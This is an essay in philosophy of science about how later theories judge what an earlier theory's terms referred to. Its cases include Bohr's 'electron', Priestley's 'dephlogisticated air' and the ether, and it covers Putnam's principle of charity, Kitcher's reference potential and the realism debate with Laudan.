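# Retrospective charity and how successor theories judge what their predecessors meant

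## What does it mean to say that an earlier theory's words referred to something?

When scientists replace a theory, later readers have to decide what, if anything, the old theory's words were about. Philosophers of science treat this as a question about reference, the relation between a word and the thing or kind of thing it picks out. In his later works, for example, Galileo used "heaviness" for a quality inside earthly bodies that makes them fall, and he took no position on what that quality fundamentally was. Half a century later, Newton explained the same falls by a force between the body and the Earth, which raises the question of whether Galileo had been referring to that force. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat 2025) lists other candidates that a physicist today could propose: the large-scale properties of bodies near the ground, the curved spacetime of general relativity,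 or collections of gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity in a quantum theory. Galileo could not have chosen from this list, because most of it uses ideas that nobody had in 1638. People who accept later physics ask what he was referring to, and they answer in their own vocabulary.

This report calls the replaced theory the predecessor, the theory that replaced it the successor, and a later judgement about what the predecessor's words referred to a retrospective verdict. The words in question are called theoretical terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, philosophers before the 1980s used that label only for words for unobservable things, such as "proton", but now use it for any scientific term. Most of the disputed words are for unobservable things, because nobody can settle what those words refer to by pointing. People can refer to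 something even if their beliefs about it are wrong, as when someone who thinks that whales are fish still refers to whales.

Someone judging an earlier theory in retrospect may decide that one of its words had the same referent as a modern word. This is called reference continuity, and the usual example is "electron". Most philosophers hold that J. J. Thomson in the 1890s and the quantum physicists of the 1920s were talking about the same particles, however much they disagreed about them. A judge may instead decide that the word had no referent, which is the common view of "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies give off. A judge may also find that a word, such as Galileo's "heaviness", has several candidate referents and that nothing in how he used it settles which one he meant.

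The remaining possibility is that a word referred on some occasions and failed to on others. In 1774 the chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas he estimated to be five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning. He called it "dephlogisticated air", on the theory that air without phlogiston would readily absorb phlogiston. No gas fits that description. Yet Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, thinks that Priestley referred to oxygen when he pointed at his jar, since he had isolated it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher added that the same phrase referred to nothing when Priestley used it to mean whatever gas fitted the phlogiston theory's description.

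### Three families of theories of reference

Whether someone judges that an earlier theory's words referred to something depends heavily on what they think connects words to things. The simplest accounts are descriptive theories, which go back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. They hold that a term refers to whatever uniquely fits the description speakers associate with it, and to nothing if nothing fits. For scientific words, Rudolf Carnap and later David Lewis used the whole theory as the description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* describes joining all the sentences of a theory of electrons into one long sentence, Θ, and replacing each occurrence of "electron" with a variable x. "Electron" then means "the thing x such that Θ(x)".

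This makes continuity very hard to obtain. Physicists who first experimented on electrons firmly believed that each one has a definite position and momentum at all times, and a fixed mass and charge. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out the first belief, and as Hao notes, quantum field theory has made even the second controversial. If all of that belongs to the description, the early word "electron" referred to nothing. A descriptivist can shorten the description to the beliefs that lasted, but a short description may also fit things that have little else in common. The choice of beliefs also looks ad hoc, because it is easy to know which ones to drop once the successor theory has shown which were false.

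Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed causal theories of reference in the 1970s, partly to take this burden off the speaker. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains the idea, somebody first attaches a word to a kind at a "dubbing", by perceiving or describing samples. Other people borrow the word from those who were there and pass it on. The word refers to everything with the same internal structure as the samples, whether or not anyone knows what that structure is. People who said "gold" were therefore referring to the element with atomic number 79 even before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Putnam supported this view with a thought experiment about Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows modern chemistry, and an Earthling and his double have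 exactly the same thoughts about what they both call "water". Putnam concluded that they nevertheless refer to different substances, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's words refer to.

A word for something unobservable has to be introduced with a rule like "let this word stand for whatever causes these effects". This makes continuity easy, because every theory of electricity is then about the cause of electrical effects, and a later theory can describe that cause more accurately than an earlier one did. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out, such a word cannot fail to refer if the effects have some cause. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever causes combustion, they were talking about oxygen and phlogiston exists, which hardly anyone is willing to say.

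Even theStandard examples raise problems for the causal theory of reference. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn granted that the theory comes very close to working for "gold", but argued that it fails for "water", because "H₂O" also covers ice and steam. Chemists in 1750 thought liquidity was essential to water, and they did not revise their classification to let one chemical species be solid, liquid or gas until the 1780s. The modern description that matches the old word is therefore "liquid H₂O", which uses two properties where the causal theory was supposed to need only one. Kuhn asked why, if two were needed, there might not be three or four. His point is a narrow one, since "liquid H₂O" is a perfectly good modern description and picks out nearly the right samples. But it does show that samples alone don't fix what a word refers to, because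 they resemble one another in many respects and somebody has to say which respect makes them the same kind of thing.

Causal-descriptive theories combine the two approaches. Hao quotes a version by Stathis Psillos, on which a term refers to x if and only if x causes the relevant phenomena and fits a description, D, of how it causes them. "Phlogiston" now fails to refer, as most people want it to, because burning bodies were supposed to release phlogiston but actually combine with oxygen. The difficulty is deciding how much D should include. If it includes a great deal, nothing will satisfy it after the next change of theory, but if it includes very little, almost any cause will. Psillos proposed keeping only the core causal description, which is what must be true of a thing for it to play the causal role the theory gives it.

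Philosophers still disagree about what belongs to that core, and so about which words referred. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels as waves in a medium, the luminiferous ether. Psillos, Rivat and Putnam don't dispute the physics or the history, but they disagree about what, if anything, the term referred to. Psillos concludes that "luminiferous ether" referred to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field, since the field plays the same part in how light travels. Rivat disagrees because Maxwell's ether was mechanical and had a molecular constitution, and the field has neither feature. Putnam had earlier listed "aether" with "phlogiston" among the words that refer to nothing.

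### What depends on the verdict

These disagreements became urgent in 1962, when Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend separately described successive theories as "incommensurable". The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. Applied to theories, it meant, among other things, that words change their meaning, and sometimes their referents, when the theory changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives Kuhn's example of "planet", which included the Sun but not the Earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the Earth but not the Sun in Copernicus's. Feyerabend made a similar claim about "mass", "length" and "time" before and after Einstein. He also concluded that if two theories give different meanings to the same sentence, a prediction from one cannot strictly contradict a prediction from the other,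 even when the two are worded identically. On this view, Einstein did not correct Newton's account of mass, because he used the word to mean something else.

Many readers took Kuhn's claim that rival theories are incommensurable to mean that scientists have no rational way to choose between them. Kuhn protested that he had never said this. McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, rereads the texts and finds Kuhn insisting that scientists can still compare incommensurable theories by their accuracy, scope and fruitfulness. Kuhn later narrowed the thesis to one about translation. Certain clusters of interdependent terms in an old science have no equivalents in its successor's language, although a historian can learn to use them, as one learns a foreign language.

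Defenders of the causal theory replied differently. As Raatikainen summarises their proposal, sameness of reference is enough for comparing two theories, however much meanings change. If Newton and Einstein both referred to mass, they can disagree about it. This reply works where the referent is judged to be the same, but not for "planet", because on Kuhn's account its referents changed too.

Whether an earlier theory's terms referred matters most to the argument over scientific realism, the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Putnam saw a threat to realism while he was defending it. If the theoretical terms of the science of fifty years ago turned out not to refer, we would have to expect that today's don't either.

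In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) set out to show that a theory can refer and still fail, and that it can succeed without referring. Two theories illustrate the first claim. Chemical atomism did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it, and the theory that continents move went some thirty years without success. The best case for the second claim is the optical ether, which was used to explain reflection, refraction, polarisation and more. Augustin Fresnel's version of the ether theory made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, and experiment confirmed it. Laudan listed twelve such theories, including the phlogiston theory, the caloric theory of heat and the humoral theory of medicine. He suggested that for every highly successful theory that refers, one could find half a dozen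 once successful theories that do not.

Any ratio of successful theories whose central terms failed to refer to those whose terms did refer is guesswork. Nobody has agreed on how to count theories or how much success a theory needs to qualify, and few people would put the humours on a level with modern physiology. Whatever the ratio, the ether theory alone is awkward for anyone who infers reference from success, because it was successful even though there is no ether. Realists have mostly responded by arguing that the parts of the theory that produced its successful predictions survived in later physics.

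Every entry on Laudan's list presupposes a retrospective verdict about reference. Laudan took over Putnam's sorting, on which Bohr's "electron", Mendel's "gene" and Dalton's "atom" refer while "phlogiston" and "aether" do not, and used it against Putnam. If Psillos is right about the ether, the list loses its most impressive example, whereas a strict descriptive theory of reference would add early electron physics to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory change objects that a critic of realism begs the question by adopting a theory of reference that guarantees failure. That seems right, and it applies equally to a realist who adopts one that guarantees success. We need a theory of reference before the historical record can settle the dispute, and both sides have an interest in which one we choose.

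### Charity and humanity

A theory of reference is also not enough to settle whether an earlier theory's words referred to something. Whoever is judging has to work out from old texts what the writers believed and were trying to say, and philosophers of language have proposed two main maxims for doing this. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language, and remarked that if the speakers seem to be asserting obvious absurdities, a bad translation is a more likely explanation than that they really believe them. Donald Davidson turned this into a general condition on understanding anyone, known as the principle of charity. Interpreters must assign meanings that make speakers mostly right by the interpreters' own standards, because without a large background of agreement they can't tell what a belief is about.

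Richard Grandy replied in 1973 that making a speaker's statements true is the wrong aim for an interpreter. Under his principle of humanity, the interpreter attributes beliefs and desires that fit together as a person's would in the speaker's situation, including mistaken beliefs. Grandy imagined a party guest who says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The guest can see a man holding a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person actually drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of the guest's sight. An interpreter who applied charity mechanically would take the remark as a truth about the man in the garden, whereas one who followed the principle of humanity would take it as an understandable mistake about the man with the water, as any sensible listener would.

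The two principles usually agree, because people in the speaker's position would mostly be right about ordinary things. They disagree when the speaker had good reasons for a false belief, which is common in superseded science. Retrospective charity means interpreting earlier scientists as referring to things, or stating truths, that the later theory recognises. Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt is the best-known rule of this kind.

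Kuhn's own way of reading was closer to the principle of humanity. As a graduate student in the 1940s he found parts of Aristotle's physics nonsensical, until he realised that the word translated as "motion" covered growth and other kinds of change as well as change of place. The passages then made sense, though that did not make them true. His reading of Max Planck matters more, because Planck's early papers on radiation contain an "energy element" *hν* that looks just like the later quantum, an indivisible packet of energy. A charitable reader will take it to be the quantum, but Kuhn concluded that until 1907 Planck was dividing a continuous range of energies only in thought, and still allowed a body to have any energy between the divisions.

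## Why give earlier scientists the benefit of the doubt?

Kuhn read Planck without presuming that he meant what later physicists meant by the same symbols. Putnam thought interpreters should start from that presumption. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1976) considers speakers who introduce a word by describing what it stands for, but who get the description wrong because they are mistaken about the facts. He says an interpreter should assume that these speakers would accept a reasonable reformulation of their description that does pick something out. This is roughly his principle of the benefit of the doubt, which he also calls the "principle of charity".

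Putnam's main example is Niels Bohr's "electron". In Bohr's 1913 model, electrons travel round the nucleus on definite orbits. According to quantum mechanics nothing does that, so Bohr's description, taken strictly, fits nothing. But some particles come close. They have the charge and mass that Bohr gave to electrons, each hydrogen atom has one, and an electric current in a wire is a flow of them. Putnam concludes that Bohr was referring to these particles and had some false beliefs about them. He adds that Bohr kept using the word "electron", without explanation, when he helped develop quantum mechanics, evidently giving his younger self the benefit of the doubt.

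The causal theory of reference is not enough on its own to show that Bohr's word "electron" referred to electrons. Nobody can hold up a sample of electrons, so physicists have to introduce the word through a description, and nothing fits the description Bohr gave.

A causal theorist could drop the description and let the word refer to whatever prompted people to introduce it, but then "phlogiston" refers too. To avoid this, Michael Devitt, who developed the causal theory in detail, suggested in conversation that a term refers only if an "appropriate" aspect of reality prompted its use. Cummiskey (1992) reports this suggestion in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* and replies that until somebody explains what makes an aspect appropriate, the realist's claim that the terms of mature sciences typically refer is trivially true.

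Putnam's principle is a compromise between these positions. The description still counts, but the interpreter may repair it, so whether a term refers depends on how much repair is reasonable. Putnam requires that it be clear, given what we now know, how to reformulate the description so that it refers, and that the context leave no ambiguity about how to do it. The things it then picks out must also play somewhat the same roles as the things the earlier scientists described. He refuses to extend the benefit of the doubt to phlogiston or the ether. He doesn't say how much of a role has to survive, and he gives no argument about phlogiston, presumably because he expected no reader to object.

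The words "given what we now know" also matter, because the interpreter makes the repairs with information the speaker lacked. Putnam is making a claim about Mendel when he writes that the gene of molecular biology is surely what Mendel intended to talk about, but not when he adds that it is "certainly what he should have intended to talk about".

### An argument from an unwelcome conclusion

Putnam's argument for the principle begins with a threat to realism that he had noticed while defending realism. Its steps are roughly as follows.

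1. If interpreters hold earlier scientists to their exact descriptions, hardly any theoretical term from more than fifty years ago refers to anything that present science recognises.
2. If theoretical terms have always turned out not to refer, we should expect today's terms to turn out the same way. Putnam calls this the meta-induction.
3. If no theoretical term refers, then all sentences about electrons or genes are false, or get their truth values from some arbitrary convention, and truth stops being an interesting notion in theoretical science.
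4. A good theory of reference should therefore block the meta-induction.
5. Giving earlier scientists the benefit of the doubt blocks it, because many of their terms then refer after all.

The problem is in the fourth step. Putnam calls blocking the meta-induction a "desideratum", which means something one wants. An accountant might value a firm's old stock generously because the firm would otherwise be insolvent. The valuation may be correct, but the threat of insolvency is no evidence that it is. Similarly, realism would be in difficulty if Bohr's "electron" had no referent, but that is no evidence that it had one.

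A realist can improve the argument by supposing that physics itself gives us good grounds for thinking that "electron" refers today. The meta-induction then has a false conclusion, so something in it must be wrong. This reasoning is respectable, but it doesn't identify the error. The earlier terms may have referred after all, or they may have failed to refer but be a poor guide to the present because current theories have passed many more tests. Someone who takes the second view can reject the meta-induction and still think that Bohr was referring to nothing in 1913. A sceptic won't grant that we have good grounds for thinking "electron" refers, and won't be persuaded by a record of continuity if realists chose the rule that produced it for that purpose.

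Putnam's rule does not guarantee continuity. An interpreter can repair Bohr's description only because quantum mechanics includes particles with about the right charge and mass. Physicists might have ended up with a theory without such particles. If that kept happening, Putnam says, the benefit of the doubt would always be unreasonable and reference would "collapse". He predicts that people would still use the word "true", but would mean something closer to "justified by the theory we now accept".

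The case for charity therefore depends a good deal on how theories actually succeed one another. Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, says that earlier theories are very often limiting cases of later ones, as Newton's mechanics is approximately right at low speeds, and that this is why we can regard terms as keeping their reference through most changes of theory. Historians can check whether theories do succeed one another in this way. Some of the continuity exists because scientists wanted it. On Putnam's account, a physicist who believes that the current theory's terms refer will consider only replacements that can assign referents to them. But scientists could not create continuity at will, because a new theory also has to fit the observations, and Putnam notes that preserving the old mechanisms is often the hardest way to achieve that fit. He counts the discoveries of Neptune and the positron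 among the strategy's successes.

I don't think this closes the gap between resemblance and reference. Convergence establishes that the later theory contains something resembling what the earlier scientists described. A sceptic can accept this about Bohr's electrons, even if the charge matches to the last decimal place, and still deny that Bohr was referring to the particles we recognise. The principle is supposed to justify the inference from resemblance to reference, but its usefulness to realists does not show that the inference is correct.

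Putnam's statement of the principle suggests a better kind of support, because it includes the claim that the speakers would accept the reformulation, and evidence can bear on that claim. There is some evidence for Bohr, who lived through the change of theory and kept the word, although this mainly shows what he was willing to say once he had the new theory. There is no such evidence for Mendel and Dalton, who died long before anyone could ask them.

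Douven (2000) is more severe in *Theoretical Terms and the Principle of the Benefit of Doubt*. He treats the principle as a supplement that Putnam introduced to make the causal theory apply to theoretical terms in general. He argues that the principle has no justification and, as it stands, cannot be given one. If he is right, a causal theorist who gives up the principle still has an account of "gold" but needs a new one for "electron". The qualification "as it stands" leaves room for a revised principle, perhaps one that requires evidence about what each speaker would have accepted.

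### Davidson's defence of charity

Davidson's argument for charity does not depend on a wish to save realism. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he imagines that a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Your companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently.

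Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends both on what he means by it and on what he believes, so we can work out either only by assuming something about the other. With a friend, we can rely on everything else we know about him. With speakers of an unknown language we have no such knowledge, and Davidson argues that we can start only by assuming general agreement. We match each of their sentences with circumstances that hold, "in our own opinion", when they accept it. An interpreter therefore has to be charitable. Davidson thinks it makes no sense to worry that charity might lead us into massive error, because until we have matched their sentences with ours there is nothing to be mistaken about.

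Even if charity is compulsory, a historian doesn't have to read Bohr as referring to electrons. Davidson requires us to count other people right in most matters, and a modern chemist already agrees with Priestley about most matters, including the jars, the candles, the red powder and which gas made a flame burn more brightly. That is enough agreement to understand Priestley, and to find out that he believed in phlogiston and was wrong. Davidson explicitly leaves room for errors that an interpreter can explain, and Priestley's is easy to explain. An interpreter could decide that a dozen theoretical words in an old book refer to nothing and still agree with the writer about most matters.

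Davidson even denies that there has to be an answer in such cases. When other people think differently from us, he says, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than their concepts. Putnam and Feyerabend's disagreement about Bohr is much like this. Putnam says that Bohr had false beliefs about electrons, while Feyerabend says that he had a different concept of the electron, which nothing fits. Appealing to Davidson may therefore not help Putnam, since Davidson would apparently let either of them describe the case in his own way.

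Davidson's argument also gives no special standing to later science. Interpreters have only their own beliefs to work from, and this was as true of Priestley as it is of us. When Priestley read Antoine Lavoisier, the chemist who replaced phlogiston with oxygen, he could have taken "oxygen" as a new name for dephlogisticated air. On that reading, Lavoisier was right about what the gas does and wrong to deny that phlogiston exists. Lavoisier could have read Priestley just as charitably and still concluded that phlogiston does not exist. We side with Lavoisier because the chemical evidence favours him, and Davidson's argument adds nothing to that evidence.

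This makes it risky to use the name "charity" for both principles. Davidson has a serious argument that interpreters must assume a great deal of agreement, but nothing follows from it about any particular theoretical word. Putnam uses his principle to draw conclusions about particular words, and he needs a separate argument for those conclusions.

### By what right do current theories serve as the benchmark?

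In *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, Hardin and Rosenberg (1982) offered realists two ways of dealing with Laudan's list of successful theories whose terms did not refer. One was to say that a theory may be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Their example was Mendel's theory, which Laudan (1984) took up in his reply, *Realism without the Real*. Hardin and Rosenberg thought Mendel's laws of inheritance were close to the truth, but held that modern biologists recognise no single thing like Mendel's gene. Putnam had looked at the same modern biology and counted "gene" among the clear cases of successful reference. So even people who agree about the current science and want to defend realism can disagree about whether a word refers.

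The alternative was to let causal role determine reference, so that an old word refers to whatever we now think plays many of the causal and explanatory roles that earlier scientists gave to its supposed referent. Dalton's "atom" then refers to something, although nothing fits his description of atoms. So does "ether", because physicists now use the electromagnetic field to explain much of what their predecessors explained by the ether. Hardin and Rosenberg were prepared to say that "'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field all along", which again contradicts Putnam.

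Laudan objected that Hardin and Rosenberg make reference far too easy. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their tendency towards a natural place, Descartes by vortices of matter, and Newton by gravitational attraction. The three explanations have much the same role, yet hardly anyone would say that Aristotle and Descartes were referring to Newton's force, especially since neither had any place for action at a distance. The three men agreed that something makes heavy bodies fall, but not on what it was. Laudan argued that Hardin and Rosenberg confuse having the same problems to solve with believing in the same things. If they were right, one could find out what a theory refers to from what it is meant to explain, with little need to read what it asserts.

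Hardin and Rosenberg could answer by specifying the role in more detail. Newton's force, for instance, weakens with the square of the distance, unlike Aristotle's natural places. But the more detail they add, the less certain it is that the electromagnetic field plays the role of the ether, which physicists had expected to be a mechanical medium. Putnam covered this difficulty with the word "reasonable". Cummiskey tries to do better by using Richard Boyd's idea that scientists often get a rough idea from a guiding metaphor of what kind of thing a new term is for. The term refers if later research shows that what prompted its use is roughly similar to what the metaphor implies, and otherwise it is empty. This allows some terms to fail, but somebody still has to judge what counts as roughly similar.

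Making reference easy also has a drawback. Laudan pointed out in 1981 that anyone can combine terms that refer with the word "not" to produce any number of hopeless theories, all of whose terms refer. The fact that a theory's terms refer therefore does little to explain why it succeeds, and realists cared about reference because they wanted to explain success.

Laudan's harder question was why anyone should judge Mendel by modern genetics. Realists usually answer that modern genetics is very successful, and that success is a sign that a theory is right about what exists. Hardin and Rosenberg could not easily give that answer, because they had just conceded that Mendel's theory was successful but wrong about what exists. Laudan said this left realism "a semantics in search of an epistemology".

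Putnam asked what theory we could use other than our own, and he is right that nobody can judge Bohr by a theory that doesn't exist yet. But having to use current theory doesn't make its results correct. The verdict that Bohr was referring to electrons is better understood as conditional on present physics being right about what exists. Physicists a century from now might have to withdraw that verdict without having learned anything new about Bohr.

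Laudan depends on current theory too, since he calls the theories on his list non-referring "by present lights". He can reply that he is only using the realists' own standard against them. Stanford (2003) notes in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that a sceptic doesn't need even that standard, because successful theories have contradicted one another and at most one of a contradictory set can be true. This argument works for truth, but I don't see how it could work for reference. Two theories can contradict each other about the same thing, so a sceptic who says a particular word failed to refer still has to rely on some view of what exists.

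Laudan overstates his case. He writes that if success and reference don't always go together, there is "no reason whatever" to believe what our most successful theories say about the world. Doctors rely on tests that sometimes give false positives, and a realist could likewise treat success as fallible evidence. The strength of that evidence would depend on what share of successful theories had central terms that referred. But to work out that share, the realist must decide whether the old terms referred, and can do so only by assuming that current theories are right about what exists.

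## Can an interpreter avoid reading modern beliefs into past speakers?

Under Putnam's rule, an interpreter decides once for each word whether it referred, and needs later science to decide how much repair is reasonable. Philip Kitcher proposed judging each use of a word separately, by asking what the speaker was trying to do on that occasion. If speakers' own intentions settle which uses referred, an interpreter may be able to identify those uses without attributing modern beliefs to the speakers.

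### How Kitcher sorts the uses of a word

Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, determines what a single utterance refers to by tracing the chain of events that led the speaker to produce it. If a chemist learned the word from colleagues and means by it whatever they mean, the historian has to go back to their uses, and from those to earlier ones. The search ends at what Kitcher calls an initiating event, in which someone either was in contact with a thing and meant to name it or its kind, or meant to refer to whatever fitted a certain description. The utterance refers to whatever that person singled out, if anything.

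Kitcher thinks that scientists keep making new links between a word and the world, whereas causal theorists tend to write as if every use of a word led back to one baptism. For instance, chemists can often produce the same substance in several ways, and those in one subfield may fix the reference of its name by one method of production while others use a different method or a description. A word's reference potential is the whole set of initiating events that a community accepts for it. People who use one word in all these ways presuppose, perhaps wrongly, that the events single out the same thing.

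The speaker's dominant intention determines which event lies behind a particular use of a term. According to Kitcher, scientists generally try to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to refer to natural kinds, and to refer to things they can specify. These aims can conflict. He imagines two scientists who give the same description. One hopes it picks out a natural kind and will abandon it if it doesn't. The other will keep it even if the things that fit it have little in common. The two could write identical sentences and refer to different things. The historian identifies the dominant intention by looking for the hypothesis that best explains why the speaker said what he did, given his surroundings and his other behaviour. Kitcher judges such explanations by Grandy's principle of humanity, so the historian should attribute thoughts that a person in the speaker's position could have had.

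This gives Kitcher a moderate answer to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Discoveries add some initiating events to a word's reference potential and remove others. Scientists may eventually replace all the original events, though never all at once. There may then be no modern word that matches the old one in all its uses, but a modern historian can still say what each use referred to.

Kitcher used this method to conclude that Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to something real on some occasions but not on others. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) give an example of a successful use, in which Priestley meant the stuff that he and his mice had breathed in an experiment. Kitcher concludes that some of what Priestley said about this stuff was both true and new.

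### What decides which uses referred?

Priestley saw no such division among his uses. He believed that the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston, so he thought that naming one was naming the other. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher’s Theory of Conceptual Progress*, discusses Psillos's objection that intentions as interwoven as Priestley's cannot be separated so that one of them dominates. Psillos added that Priestley would have made the same assertions about the gas whether he picked it out by theory or by its detectable qualities. This is a difficulty for Kitcher, who chooses between hypotheses about reference by how well they explain what a speaker said.

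If Priestley's intentions do not separate the uses that refer from the uses that don't, something else must. Christina McLeish calls this the discrimination problem and argues that Kitcher cannot solve it.

We know that the jar contained oxygen and that nothing fits the phlogiston theory's description. An interpreter could use this knowledge to decide that Priestley had the jar in mind when his sentence is true of oxygen, and the theory in mind when it isn't. His success in referring would then depend on our beliefs, and McLeish objects that this violates the principle of humanity, which Kitcher had adopted. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, calls a similar difficulty the retrospection problem: interpreters choose afterwards which beliefs fix reference, and the historical speakers have no part in the choice.

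An interpreter can sometimes use modern knowledge without reading modern beliefs into past speakers. Kitcher holds that early geneticists, even those who opposed the chromosome theory, referred to segments of chromosomes, because those segments produced the effects the geneticists were tracking in their breeding experiments. Establishing what produced those effects took further biological research. But modern biology can't establish whether a particular geneticist used "gene" to refer to whatever produced them, because that is a fact about the geneticist.

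An interpreter could leave beliefs out and appeal to physical facts, such as the fact that the gas Priestley collected and named was oxygen. McLeish replies that such facts don't determine what a word refers to, because of a difficulty Kuhn raised about samples of water. Someone names a sample as a member of some kind, but contact with the sample doesn't settle which kind. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Kitcher had earlier considered it for a tiger, which is also a carnivore, mammal and vertebrate. He answered that whoever introduces the word "tiger" has a certain similarity in mind and would withhold the word from many other carnivores and mammals.

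The gas is a harder case. Sankey explains in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that Priestley took the contents of his jar to be a kind of air, and that phlogiston chemists thought of air as a single element whose varieties differed in the phlogiston and impurities they held. Lavoisier took the same contents to be a gas, a chemical element in an expanded state. If the category a speaker has in mind helps determine what he refers to, Priestley may have referred to nothing even while pointing at the jar, because there is no elemental air for his sample to be a variety of. He would have referred to the gas if he had a vaguer category in mind, such as "the stuff in this jar that makes a candle flare", but Kitcher would have to show that he did.

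Kitcher's answer about the tiger already relies on what the speaker would say in other situations. One could extend it by asking what Priestley would have said if he had learned that phlogiston does not exist. He might have replied that he had been talking about the gas in the jar all along, or that dephlogisticated air had turned out to be a myth. McLeish doubts that there is a fact about which he would have said. She also sees no reason why his answer, if there is one, should determine how he actually referred. Priestley heard Lavoisier's case against phlogiston and rejected it for the rest of his life, but his rejection is weak evidence of what he would have said if convinced.

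McLeish is persuasive about this imaginary conversation, but her point doesn't extend to everything Priestley was disposed to say. In 1774 he would presumably have refused to apply the name to a gas that put candles out, and that was a fact about how he was using the word then. What he would have said after giving up phlogiston looks more like a decision about how to use the word next.

Brigandt thinks the difficulty is general. Chemists can give up a belief about acids and still be talking about acids, unless that belief fixed the reference of "acid". Kitcher therefore needs a way to tell which beliefs fix reference. He appeals to the speaker's intentions, but these may rest on a mistake. A scientist who wrongly thinks that two descriptions fit one substance will intend to use both, and an interpreter can't tell from that intention which of them fixed the reference. In another paper, *Reference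 Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005), Brigandt uses the biological term "homology" to argue that causes and descriptions together are not enough, and that an interpreter must also consider what scientists were using the concept for.

### How the chemists themselves used the names

Kitcher's defenders have some evidence from the period. Seifert, Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Reference, Natural Kinds, and Elements*, collected examples of how chemists referred to colourless gases. In most of them, someone first described how to produce the gas and at least one property by which others could recognise it. The gas had no name yet, and usually nobody had said what it was made of. If the description seemed vague, chemists added more observable properties. Names came later, often several for one gas. Some chemists used names from rival theories interchangeably when writing to or about someone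 on the other side. They could replace "dephlogisticated air" almost exactly with other names for oxygen, although the word "dephlogisticated" by itself had no equivalent in the new chemistry.

This largely answers McLeish. Chemists were already using the sort of vague category that Priestley needed, so an interpreter who attributes it to him is not importing it from the present. A follower of Lavoisier could make Priestley's gas from Priestley's instructions before anyone had settled which of the two was right about its nature. Both sides could know without hindsight that they were talking about the same gas.

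The same evidence is less helpful to Kitcher's sorting. If chemists attached the name to the recipe, then "dephlogisticated air" probably referred to oxygen nearly everywhere, even where Priestley was theorising. Similarly, people who ask for tin foil are referring to something made of aluminium, despite the name. We would have grounds for calling Priestley's phrase empty only where he stipulated that it meant air without phlogiston, or reasoned about such air in general.

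Sankey makes a related objection to a translation Kitcher once proposed, which renders "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" in some places and as a theoretical description in others. Sankey compares this with translating "bank" into French as *rive* or *banque*, depending on the context. The two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, whereas Priestley used one phrase because he thought he was talking about one substance. A reader of Kitcher's translation would learn what each use referred to, but could not see the mistake that connected them.

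### From reference to truth

Suppose a historian has established that Priestley's phrase referred to oxygen. Realists want to conclude that he said something true, but Bishop and Stich argue that realists have not justified this conclusion.

Their clearest illustration comes from psychology. Some philosophers think our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a badly mistaken theory. They assume that a theoretical word refers only to what has most of the properties the theory describes, so they conclude that "belief" refers to nothing and that there are no beliefs. William Lycan allows that everyday psychology may be badly mistaken, but he favours a causal theory of reference. He expects "belief" to refer to some inner state we do not yet understand, so he concludes that there are beliefs. Both sides assume that something is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. A relation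 that did not satisfy this principle could not be called "reference". But the two theories describe different relations between words and things, so the principle can hold for at most one of them, and neither side has shown that it holds for theirs.

Kitcher needs a similar principle. Priestley said that dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than ordinary air. On Kitcher's theory, "dephlogisticated air" here referred to oxygen, which does support combustion better. To conclude that Priestley spoke truly, Kitcher must also assume that a sentence of this form is true when its subject refers to something with the stated property. Bishop and Stich accept that this principle must hold for reference, but say that Kitcher never shows that it holds for the relation he calls reference.

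Kitcher suggested to Bishop and Stich that he could defend his inferences by comparing them to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred from the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and then inferred where it would be. Kitcher likewise inferred from Priestley's behaviour what Priestley referred to, and from that the truth of what Priestley said. Bishop and Stich reply that the astronomers had extremely well-confirmed physics behind both inferences. Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune on the evening of the day Urbain Leverrier's letter reached him, and no theory of reference has a comparable record.

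One could avoid the problem by holding that "phlogiston" refers to phlogiston, if there is any, and that there is nothing more to say about what reference is. The step from reference to existence is then trivial. But Bishop and Stich point out that it is useless as an argument, because the only way to find out whether "phlogiston" refers is to find out from chemistry whether phlogiston exists.

### Testing theories of reference against accepted verdicts

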